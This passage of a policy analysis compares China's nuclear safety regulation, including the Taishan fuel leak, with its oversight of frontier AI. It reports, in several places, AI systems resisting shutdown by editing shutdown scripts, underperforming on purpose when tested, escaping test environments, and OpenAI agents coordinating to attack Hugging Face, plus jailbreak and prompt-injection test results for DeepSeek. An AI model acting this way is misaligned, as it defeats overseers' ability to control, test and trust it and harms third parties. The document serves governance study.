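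Both routes depended on a foreign partner. China is now building mostly Hualong Ones, which have Chinese owners and usually Chinese fuel, so no French regulator will need the results of an investigation. Some of the outside channels have also weakened. FactWire closed in 2022, the Trump administration cut Radio Free Asia's funding in 2025, and the French state has bought out EDF's other shareholders. A similar leak at a Hualong One would probably reach the public as an unexplained outage or a line in the NNSA's annual report.

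Without Framatome's application, the dispute over the limit would almost certainly have stayed private. EDF could have raised it with the board, and ASN with the NNSA, without publishing anything. Framatome put the accusation in writing because American law required it to apply for permission, and the public learned of it only because someone gave the application to CNN.

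## How China oversees advanced AI today

No Chinese agency licenses the training of an AI model the way the NNSA licenses the construction of a reactor. No AI rule requires a company to get permission before training a model or testing it internally. The rules mostly start to apply when the company offers the model to the public, and the oldest and strictest concern the content that users will see.

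According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), Chinese regulators had focused for several years on registering models, moderating content and controlling data. Since 2024 officials have also written a good deal about models escaping human control, but most of it is still advice.

### Who is in charge

Several bodies oversee AI in China. The most important is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices the Chinese internet. The CAC is an office of the Communist Party's central leadership and has full ministerial rank, which the nuclear safety regulator, the NNSA, has never had.

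| Body | Main role in AI |
|---|---|
| CAC | Registers public AI services and leads on rules about content |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes the industry and regulates devices |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy and helps write AI policy |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds research and oversees research ethics |
| TC260, a national standards committee | Writes standards for cybersecurity and AI safety |
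| CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry | Tests models and organises company pledges |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Represents Chinese AI safety experts abroad |

The last of these, launched around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, is China's closest equivalent to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. But it is a network of existing universities and institutes, including CAICT, and has no legal power to test anyone's model. Lee and Hedlin (2026), in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, write that China still has no specialised central body for AI safety. They add that judging the risks of a frontier model requires both scarce expertise and coordination between all these departments, including the security services.

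Two of the bodies in the table, the planning commission and the industry ministry, exist largely to make the economy grow, and they also help write the safety rules. In May 2026 they joined the CAC in issuing China's main policy on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The policy's title includes both "standardized application" and "innovative development".

### Releasing a model to the public

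Seven agencies issued the basic rules for generative AI in 2023. A company must register its service if the service could influence public opinion, which in practice covers nearly every public chatbot. The process runs roughly like this:

1. The company checks its training data, tests the model against a technical standard and writes up the results.
2. It applies to the provincial office of the CAC, which can put its own questions to the model before sending the application to Beijing.
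3. If the central office is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list. There were 302 services on the list at the end of 2024.
4. The company also files a description of its algorithm, which an earlier rule requires within ten working days of launch.
5. After launch, it has to stop any illegal output it discovers, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

The 2024 version of TC260's technical standard listed 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and privacy breaches. The list did not include a model escaping human control. TC260 urged developers to be careful with models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware or biological weapons, but it set no tests for these behaviors.

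The pass mark would be too low for such dangers anyway. Assessors had to sample at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90% had to be acceptable, so a model could give 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude or politically awkward replies, but one useful answer about making a pathogen could be too many. Even if all 1,000 answers were acceptable, by the rule of three the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million such requests.

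Later rules added duties for particular products. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content both visibly and in its metadata. New rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the research group Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, reports that regulators softened several requirements before finishing the rules but strengthened protections for children. Companies must offer different modes for different ages and get parental consent for users under 14, and they may not offer virtual partners to minors.

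The table sorts these duties by the risk they mainly address.

| Rule | In force since | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | March 2022 | Influence on public opinion, unfair treatment of users |
| Registration and security assessment | August 2023 | Illegal or harmful content, misuse of data |
| Labelling | September 2025 | Fake content |
| Human-like services | July 2026 | Emotional dependence, harm to children |

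None of these rules is mainly about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Some help a little, because a company that has built filters for banned political content can also use them to block questions about weapons. But the 2023 rules exempt anyone who develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. If a Chinese laboratory had an accident like that with an unreleased model, the model would never have gone through the registration system.

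### Rules for agents

The May 2026 policy deals with such accidents more directly. It names "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents, as The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports, and calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour. It also says users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

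Regulators need standards before they can enforce a policy of this kind. In July 2026 TC260 published a draft on how agents interact with one another and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026). The same month, the Chinese government approved the drafting of a mandatory national standard on agent safety, meant to give regulators a legal basis for testing products and admitting them to the market. One of the three lead drafters is China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that sells AI services. Companies often help to write technical standards because they know the technology, but China Mobile's own services will be subject to the tests it proposes.

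The strictest approval requirement so far covers agents built into phones. In a notice publicised in November 2026, the Chinese government told manufacturers to have phones, tablets and wearable devices tested with their agents before the devices can connect to the network. A company that later wants to upgrade the agent must send the industry ministry a plan giving the timing, the number and type of users, and the data protections. After a trial, the company submits a report, and experts assess it before the upgrade becomes a full service.

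Staged release with checks along the way is a sensible way to handle a system whose behaviour is hard to predict. The ministry can impose it on phone assistants because phones already need a permit to connect to the network. A frontier model running in a data centre is far more powerful but needs no such permit, so its upgrade procedure may be less strict than that of a phone assistant that books restaurants.

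### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The fullest official account of AI's dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 writes under the CAC's guidance and has revised every year. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 said in the 2024 version that it could not rule out future AI copying itself, acquiring resources and competing with humans for control. In the 2025 version, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment regard the framework as a broad statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

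TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out on 14 September 2026, shortly before President Xi Jinping met President Trump in Washington. The committee describes models that kept running after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. It says others performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. It also says that AI may be starting to speed up its own development, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control.

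The list is frank for a government-backed document, and it goes beyond censorship. But TC260 attributes the cases to industry reports and does not mention any that a Chinese developer reported to the government.

The committee is also even-handed about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and which Chinese companies specialise in. It says that users can remove the safety features and that the developer can't then fix every copy, but it also criticises closed models, the usual American kind, because outsiders can't easily audit them. But it classes other countries' export controls as a safety risk, which has more to do with the chip dispute than with accidents.

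The appendices set out five grades of risk and a scheme for managing agents, according to the Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (OhmyNews, 2026). Each agent would have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A human would approve high-risk actions, and the operator would cancel an agent's credentials when retiring it. TC260 grades risk by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it spreads, so a very capable model could in principle rank high before many people use it.

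The Framework's main weakness is that it is voluntary, though law professor Wen Yuheng said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark. Chinese companies often take such benchmarks seriously because they expect some to become rules. The committee calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and makes preventing risks the starting point of governance.

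Officials admit that testing is behind. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre says China urgently needs regular professional tests for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Another official says the system is meant to combine companies' own assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. It would resemble nuclear inspection, provided regulators have staff who can do the spot checks.

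### Laws and accident reports

China has no general AI law. Scholars have drafted three model laws, and a foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that the government was speeding up its research into legislation. For now, the main statute is the Cybersecurity Law. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI, which took effect in January 2026. The article supports AI research and computing infrastructure, and promises better ethical rules, risk assessment and safety regulation. AI Safety in China judged it a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for developers.

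China's rules for reporting AI incidents are patchy too. In September 2025 TC260 published a guide to classifying and responding to AI security incidents, but it is voluntary and doesn't explicitly address frontier risks. A binding rule in force since November 2025 covers cybersecurity incidents in general. Under it, most network operators must report a serious incident to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours, while operators of critical infrastructure have one hour.

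Those deadlines are much shorter than the months that passed before anyone told the public about the Taishan fuel. But the rule is aimed at operators whose own systems suffer harm. It isn't clear that a laboratory would have to report a model that escaped and attacked someone else, and it almost certainly wouldn't have to report a dangerous ability that it found in testing. There is no channel for reporting a warning sign without an accident, the AI equivalent of gas building up slowly in the coolant.

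### What the laboratories promise and publish

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that covered testing by simulated attackers, safety teams and transparency. In November 2026, twenty organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a pact on AI agents. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026), the pact provides for risk assessment, monitoring and a circuit-breaker for abnormal behaviour. Neither the commitments nor the pact is enforceable.

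At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu, now Z.AI, joined mostly Western companies in pledging to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model that exceeded them. The signatories were supposed to publish their thresholds by February 2025, but Zhipu missed the deadline. It may have become more cautious since then, as a September 2026 issue of AI Safety in China noted a staged release of its GLM-5.3 model.

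Institutes have published most of the tests for catastrophic risks. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested leading models for dangers such as self-replication, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. It used a yellow line for caution and a red line for unacceptable risk. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. In an August 2026 update to its risk monitor, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

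CAICT has published its results on the security of coding models, as AI Safety in China reported. DeepSeek released safety results for its R1 model in 2025, mostly about harmful answers and attempts to bypass its filters. Leading American companies publish longer reports on cyber and biological dangers when they release a model, and few Chinese companies publish anything comparable.

Foreigners can test many Chinese models because their weights are open. In August 2026 researchers said that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. As with Taishan, the public heard the alarming news from abroad, but this time it didn't depend on a leaked memo, because any competent laboratory could download the model and test it. Foreigners would lose this access if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models, and they have never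 had it for models kept for internal use.

### The channel with the United States

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry's account used only "AI".

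Such a channel could be useful in an accident like OpenAI's. If an escaped American agent turned up inside a Chinese power company, the American government would need a quick way to explain that it wasn't an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that investment manager Stephen Wu told AFP the details matter most. The governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident and who would take the calls.

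They hadn't done so publicly two months later. In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release and to set up direct alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

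Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carried the Chinese account, in which Xi asked for more communication on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day Bessent announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this. The announcement also does not address accidents at laboratories. By late November there was no public sign that the incident channel was working, and the leaders were due to meet again in mid-December.

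Lee and Hedlin think a more basic problem is that neither government routinely gets the information it would need to share. American federal law doesn't specifically require AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities either. A Chinese official could pick up the phone quickly and still have nothing to report because the laboratory hadn't told him.

### Which of a nuclear regulator's powers exist

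The table compares the NNSA's main powers with what Chinese officials can do about frontier AI under the AI rules.

| Power | For frontier AI in China |
|---|---|
| Licence to build | No. Nobody needs approval to train a model. |
| Licence to operate | Partly. Public services must register, but internal use is free. |
| Inspectors on site | Partly. Officials can inspect a public service and demand details of its training data and algorithm. They have no standing presence in laboratories. |
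| Power to stop | Partly. Officials can suspend a public service. No AI rule provides for halting a training run. |
| Event reporting | Partly. Companies report illegal content and serious cybersecurity incidents, but not dangerous capabilities or near misses. |

In an emergency, the government could do more than its formal powers suggest. In July 2021 the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, days after it listed its shares in New York. A year later the CAC fined the company about 8 billion yuan. If the leadership wanted a laboratory to stop training a model, it would almost certainly stop, whatever the AI rules provide.

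Officials can only stop a project they know about. The NNSA learns about a reactor years before it starts, because the operator needs a licence at each stage, whereas the CAC may not learn about a frontier model until the company applies to release it or the weights appear online.

The Chinese government has not required independent monitors inside AI laboratories, which the American developer Anthropic has proposed for the industry. Its standards let developers choose whether to commission outside safety assessments. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them.

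The mandatory standard for agents would be China's first binding safety tests aimed mainly at what an AI system does. Its drafters have limited it to products and services for the public, so it would still not cover an agent that escaped during a laboratory's internal tests.

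## What the nuclear record suggests about AI oversight

China's nuclear record can support either optimism or pessimism about how the country would oversee advanced AI. Optimists see a government that took a dangerous technology seriously and built a competent regulator for it, while pessimists see a regulator too weak to restrain reactor builders, in a country where bad news tends to come out through foreigners.

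Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but few consider what China's nuclear regulator suggests about AI oversight. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. They cover four topics, which are domestic safety regulation, international security, international agreements and the early development of new technologies. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and too different from nuclear technology for the analogy to guide policy. This objection matters less for the two arguments here, because they are mainly about how the Chinese state behaves. The differences between the technologies still matter when they change what a regulator can see or stop.

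### The hopeful argument

*Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of a proposed AI treaty, argues briefly that competence, transparency and oversight are plausible goals in China, though it concedes that true regulatory independence is unrealistic there. It describes Chinese civil nuclear regulation as "a success story, by most accounts" and a possible precedent for AI.

Part of its evidence is that the IAEA carries out treaty-based inspections in China. But those inspections check that nuclear material at sites China has offered for inspection doesn't go into weapons. The relevant precedent is the IAEA's safety reviews, which happen only when the Chinese government invites them.

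A fuller version of the argument, which isn't any one author's position, goes as follows:

1. China's leaders recognised that a nuclear accident could be catastrophic, and built a technically able regulator.
2. They adopted foreign standards and let foreigners review the regulator.
3. They stopped approving reactors after an accident abroad.
4. They now consider advanced AI dangerous too.
5. They could therefore oversee AI as well as they have overseen reactors.

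China largely succeeded in building an able nuclear regulator, but it took a long time. The NNSA opened in 1984, and in 2010 foreign reviewers still wanted it to improve its checks of companies' safety calculations. It had those 26 years to learn while the country had only about a dozen reactors. AI officials are starting with a much bigger industry. The World Economic Forum (2025) counted more than 4,300 AI companies in China.

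Chinese officials have written AI rules much faster than nuclear ones. The basic rules for generative AI came out about eight months after ChatGPT, whereas the Nuclear Safety Law came 33 years after the National Nuclear Safety Administration was founded. The government also already has capable testers, for example at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory.

China lacks an agency with both the testers and the authority to oversee advanced AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds this problem in both China and the United States. No single American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models or deciding on their release, and a testing process that began under a June 2026 executive order is voluntary. The State Council could fix China's problem fairly quickly if it chose to, because the country already has the expertise.

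The evidence that Chinese leaders take AI risk seriously is mixed. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Party's top leadership, called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely but neglected danger. According to *AI Safety in China #19*, he also said that a driver can't accelerate with confidence if the brakes don't work, and he praised the UN's role in nuclear governance. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that China's rulers should want cheap measures that make a global AI catastrophe less likely, because one would hurt both them and the Chinese people.

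But analysts at the Carnegie Endowment judged in 2025 that the immediate priority of China's leaders was AI innovation for economic growth. They thought the government backed China's AI safety association mainly to gain a part in global discussions. Nuclear officials also wanted growth, but they had seen Chernobyl and Fukushima and knew that an accident could end their programme, whereas no AI accident has yet frightened a government that much.

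### Standards to copy and limits to measure

The IAEA began writing safety codes for nuclear plants in the 1970s, so the NNSA had codes to copy when it opened. Frontier AI has no comparable body of agreed rules. China is writing its own, and its AI Safety Governance Framework might preview later standards and regulations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Standards that China writes itself can be good, but outsiders will find it harder to judge whether China is meeting them. Foreign reviewers could make 79 recommendations and suggestions to the NNSA in 2010 because everyone had accepted the same standards. A team reviewing China's AI regulators today would first have to agree on what a good regulator does.

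A nuclear regulator can also express many of its limits as numbers. Two competent laboratories that measure the radioactivity of the same sample of a reactor's cooling water should get nearly the same answer. AI evaluations are much less settled. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, and its results will change if testers give it better tools or try harder to get past its safeguards. There is also no agreed way to convert a test score into the chance of a disaster.

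However, RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that the line between safe and dangerous uses of nuclear technology came out of political, legal and technical negotiation, not straight from physics. The Taishan limit is a small example, since France and China measure the same gas but seem to allow different amounts of it.

The numerical threshold was still useful because Framatome could allege that the NNSA had more than doubled it. If a regulator relaxed a vague AI threshold, such as a ban on models that pose "unacceptable" risks, outsiders might not be able to show that anything had changed. Agreed AI measurements would therefore help the public as well as the regulator.

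### Pausing and licensing a fast-moving technology

The pause on new reactors after Fukushima is the best evidence for the hopeful argument, but it is hard to apply to AI. The State Council has to approve every reactor, so in 2011 it could stop new projects by approving none. Nobody needs approval to train an AI model, so the government has no approval to withhold at that stage. It could suspend the registration of new public services, but it would have to issue new orders to stop companies from training models and using them internally.

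Pausing AI might also be harder for China than delaying reactors was. When it delayed reactors, it could burn more coal, and no rival gained much. If it paused its AI laboratories while American ones continued, its leaders would worry about falling behind in an industry they consider strategic. They might accept a pause after a terrible accident, particularly if the United States paused too.

The closest thing to a test so far is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Chinese experts drew on such incidents in the September version of their safety framework, but there is no public sign that officials delayed any Chinese models. This is weak evidence, since the attack killed no one and was far less frightening than Fukushima.

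Speed is another problem, though the number of models isn't the main difficulty. If projects start at a steady rate, the average number in progress equals the number started each year multiplied by the years each takes. If China starts eight reactors a year and each takes five years to build, it should have about 40 under construction, close to the 36 it had in April 2026. If ten Chinese AI companies each released three major models a year and each review took six months, the regulator would have 30 × 0.5 = 15 models under review on average.

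Fifteen is manageable, but each company would have a newer model ready by the end of a six-month review. A regulator would have to finish in weeks, or else license something that changes more slowly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a trained model is intangible, but developing one takes hugely expensive equipment and energy. Officials can find and inspect a large data centre, much as they can a power plant. They could license the data centre or the developer, and set conditions for each new model.

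China's flexible approach to nuclear rules would suit advanced AI fairly well because AI changes quickly. Breakthrough Institute's *What Can the U.S. Learn from Chinese Nuclear Deployment?* reports that the regulation on safety reviews for reactor licensing is only 13 pages long and that the rules on designing nuclear facilities total 62 pages. The NNSA decides the rest case by case, so new designs don't have to meet requirements written for old ones. But this gives reviewers more discretion, so officials in a hurry can put pressure on them.

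### The doubtful argument

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley published a doubtful argument in Foreign Affairs in 2023. According to CNAS (2023), the Washington think tank that promoted the article, they warned that Beijing's desire to hasten progress had invited disaster before. The article, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), opens with Chernobyl, where a flawed reactor design and operators' mistakes caused an accident that authoritarian officials made worse. But Chernobyl was a Soviet accident, and China's reactors have nearly four decades less of bad luck and bad management to answer for. The Taishan case gives doubters something more specific, and their argument could run like this:

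1. China's nuclear regulator is weaker than the officials who want growth.
2. The public learned about the damaged fuel at Taishan because a foreign supplier had asked its own government's ally for help.
3. Chinese frontier AI developers don't have a foreign partner of this kind.
4. Serious trouble in a Chinese AI laboratory would therefore stay hidden, and nobody outside would be able to press for a fix.

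The claim about the nuclear regulator's weakness may not carry over to AI. The NNSA's head has the same rank as the chairmen of the companies he regulates, and the state owns those companies. The CAC, which registers AI services, ranks higher than the NNSA, and most leading AI developers are private. A start-up's founder has no official rank. The state also loses electricity revenue when it shuts down one of its reactors, which doesn't happen when it stops a private chatbot.

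The CAC has used its power mostly to control content, so its strength in a dispute about safety is untested. The planning commission and the industry ministry, which want AI to grow, also help write the rules. If the leadership came to see a few laboratories as essential to competing with the United States, their founders could gain the political protection that state companies get from their rank.

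Most of the 4,300 companies use AI in ordinary products, and perhaps a dozen or so can train a frontier model, so the total number matters less than it seems. A reactor can't move, and the NNSA knows about it years before it starts, whereas an AI developer can rent computers from several providers, including some abroad, and train a model without attracting much notice.

Foreigners broke the Taishan story, as doubters point out, and Hong Kong's press and foreign-funded broadcasters had exposed earlier problems. But this evidence is biased, because outsiders know only about the problems that surfaced and can't work out what share the authorities would have disclosed anyway. The NNSA published more than 200 construction and equipment faults in its own annual reports, and the Taishan leak, though expensive, hurt no one. The record shows that China is slow to disclose awkward problems, but it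 contains no case of a hidden disaster.

### What could replace the foreign partner

The French companies could expose the trouble at Taishan because they knew the reactor well, received data from the operator and answered to governments other than China's. Chinese AI developers build most of their own models. Some use American chips, but a chip maker learns little about a model from selling the hardware.

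Outsiders would have to rely on a mixture of other sources.

| Source | A danger in a released model | An accident with an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign tests of open-weight models | Likely to find some | Can't detect it |
| Disclosure to investors | Rarely | Only if it is expensive enough |
| Leaks by employees | Possible | Possible |
| Foreign victims | Only after harm | Only if the accident reaches them |
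| Warnings between governments | Unlikely | If Chinese officials know and choose to tell |

Open-weight models are the most promising substitute, because anyone with enough computers can test them without asking the developer. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common method of getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely to follow hostile instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

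These results are more detailed than anything foreigners could learn about Taishan's fuel without French help. They aren't neutral, though. The US commerce secretary presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates, and the percentages depend on which attack method the testers chose. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone who distrusts CAISI can repeat the tests, whereas nobody outside China could check the NNSA's estimate of five leaking rods in the same way.

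Testing big models is also getting harder. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the roughly 1.1 terabytes of memory on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Government institutes can afford several such servers, but many university groups can't.

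The main limit of foreign testing is that it can start only after the weights are out, when the developer can no longer recall them. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* found no documented safety testing before DeepSeek released the weights of its V3.2 model. A foreign evaluation can embarrass a company into testing its next model, but it can't stop a dangerous model that is already released from spreading. It also can't reveal what happened during training, or whether an agent escaped from an internal test.

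Listed companies have to tell investors about risks to their business. In one filing, Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, warned that it couldn't be sure regulators would always find it in compliance, which "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences", according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. The rules required it to stop illegal information from spreading, so the warning was mostly about censorship. Investors want to know what might cost them money, which may not include a dangerous ability that hasn't hurt anyone yet. CGN's nuclear business is also listed, and it told shareholders when Taishan 1 was coming back online without explaining what had damaged the fuel. DeepSeek isn't listed, so it doesn't have to make such disclosures.

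Leaks could reveal more than filings, because an employee may know about an accident that the company never discloses. AI researchers often change employers and talk to colleagues abroad, and an engineer can copy an internal report in seconds. But the Taishan documents came from people who worked within the reach of French or American institutions. A Chinese employee who sent similar material to a foreign journalist might be accused of leaking commercial or state secrets, so relying on many people to take that risk would be unwise.

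Treaty notification is the weakest substitute at present. A 1986 convention requires countries to give early warning of a nuclear accident if radioactive material may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The Taishan leak was far below that threshold. The new US–China channel for AI incidents could have the same gap. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, and neither defines an incident. Bessent spoke in November of warnings about "serious incidents", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A dangerous ability that a laboratory notices in testing might not qualify.

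### The attack on Hugging Face

The skeptical argument would be much stronger if developers in other countries reliably found and disclosed their own accidents, but the most advanced American developer did not do so in July 2026.

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, according to its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, also investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored.

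| | Taishan 1 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who told the public | CNN, from a French supplier's memo | The victim |
| Time from problem to publicity | About eight months | Three to five days |
| Who knew first | The operator | The victim, before the developer understood what had happened |
| Detailed explanation | About two years after the leak began, from a French institute | About six weeks after the attack, from OpenAI and outside investigators |

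So discovery by outsiders happens in other countries as well as China. Developers everywhere have reasons not to look too hard for their own mistakes, and sometimes they don't notice them. OpenAI's problem was arguably worse than the Taishan operator's in one respect, because the operator at least knew its fuel was leaking. Another American developer, Anthropic, disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

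The cases differ more in what happened afterwards. OpenAI published a technical report and let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour, under pressure from the press and Congress. The NNSA estimated in June 2021 that about five rods were leaking, but neither it nor CGN seems to have published a final count or the old coolant limit. The political system doesn't fully explain this difference, since an attack on another company is much harder to keep quiet than gas inside a sealed circuit. But American developers also face journalists, senators and courts, which can make staying silent risky.

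If a Chinese laboratory's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company would probably have disclosed the attack just as quickly, because disclosure didn't depend on the attacker. But OpenAI could identify its agents from its own records. If a Chinese laboratory recognised its agents and said nothing, the victim might never learn where they came from. American officials might also mistake an accident for a Chinese government operation, which would be more dangerous than the attack itself. Foreign victims can therefore detect an attack much as a foreign partner would, but they are much less able to explain it.

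### Proposals for an international body

An international organisation could, in principle, do the foreign partner's job permanently. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested something like the American nuclear regulator. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists three common criticisms of the first idea:

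- Governments don't agree about the danger of frontier AI in the way they agreed about nuclear weapons in 1957, when the IAEA was founded. The reply is that the key states do agree on much of the security threat, although scientists haven't reached a consensus.
- AI is software, which is harder to track than uranium. But the computers and power used to train frontier models are physical and expensive.
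- The IAEA itself has failed. Most assessments disagree, and credit it with building consensus on safeguards and monitoring compliance.

The IAEA's treaty rights of inspection cover nuclear material but not safety, so its safety staff couldn't demand the Taishan data. This suggests that an AI body modelled on the IAEA's safety work could help regulators improve but wouldn't uncover what a government wanted to hide. Inspection rights would solve that problem, which is why governments would be much less willing to grant them.

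Sharing lessons should be easier. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) looks at lessons for AI governance from nuclear safety, climate policy and global health. If one laboratory found a way to stop AI agents from escaping, every other laboratory could use it without taking anything from the first. Nuclear operators already exchange safety lessons across borders, and confidentiality helps them be candid.

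China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese government announced that by 9 November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, but it isn't clear whether the agreement as a whole is in force yet.

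WAICO will have a council and a secretariat, and its mandate covers training and capacity-building, technical standards, interoperability and open-source software, according to India's World. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists safe and trustworthy AI among WAICO's aims, but the listed functions don't include inspections or accident notification. So far WAICO looks more like the part of the IAEA that helps countries use nuclear technology than the part that checks on them.

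Waico's membership also limits it. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country signed. China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, but the Trump administration is promoting a rival initiative on AI and chip supply chains. The governments with the most expertise in testing Chinese models are therefore outside the organisation.

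WAICO could still become useful for safety. Many of its members will use Chinese models, and customers sometimes scrutinize a product more closely than allies do. British regulators could examine the Hualong One because a Chinese company wanted to build it in Britain. If Indonesia or Brazil asked for test results before using a Chinese model in its hospitals, the developer would have a commercial reason to produce them. WAICO's functions could also expand over time, as the IAEA became much more active on safety after Chernobyl.

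### Signs to watch

Outsiders would learn very little from more speeches about keeping AI under human control, or from another voluntary pledge, because both are likely whether the hopeful or the doubtful argument is right. They would learn more from developments that require sacrifices from the government or the companies, because those would be surprising if one of the arguments were correct.

| | Would favour the hopeful argument | Would favour the doubtful argument |
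|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | Officials hold back an important model because it could help with cyberattacks or weapons | Only content problems ever delay a release |
| The mandatory standard for agents | It grows to cover agents that companies use internally | The final version is weaker than the draft, or companies ignore it |
| Testing | One agency gets expert testers and the power to stop a model | The testers remain advisers |
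| A near miss | A Chinese company or agency discloses it first | Foreigners find it, and the laboratory turns out to have known |
| A grave accident abroad | Officials halt risky work in China, or quickly make tests compulsory | They publish more advice |

The companies' existing promises are an easier test. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul summit commitments had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of domestic commitments. Compliance was uneven in other countries too. If Chinese companies published risk thresholds and then delayed a model that crossed one, that would be good evidence for the hopeful argument, since they would be giving up money to keep a promise nobody could enforce.

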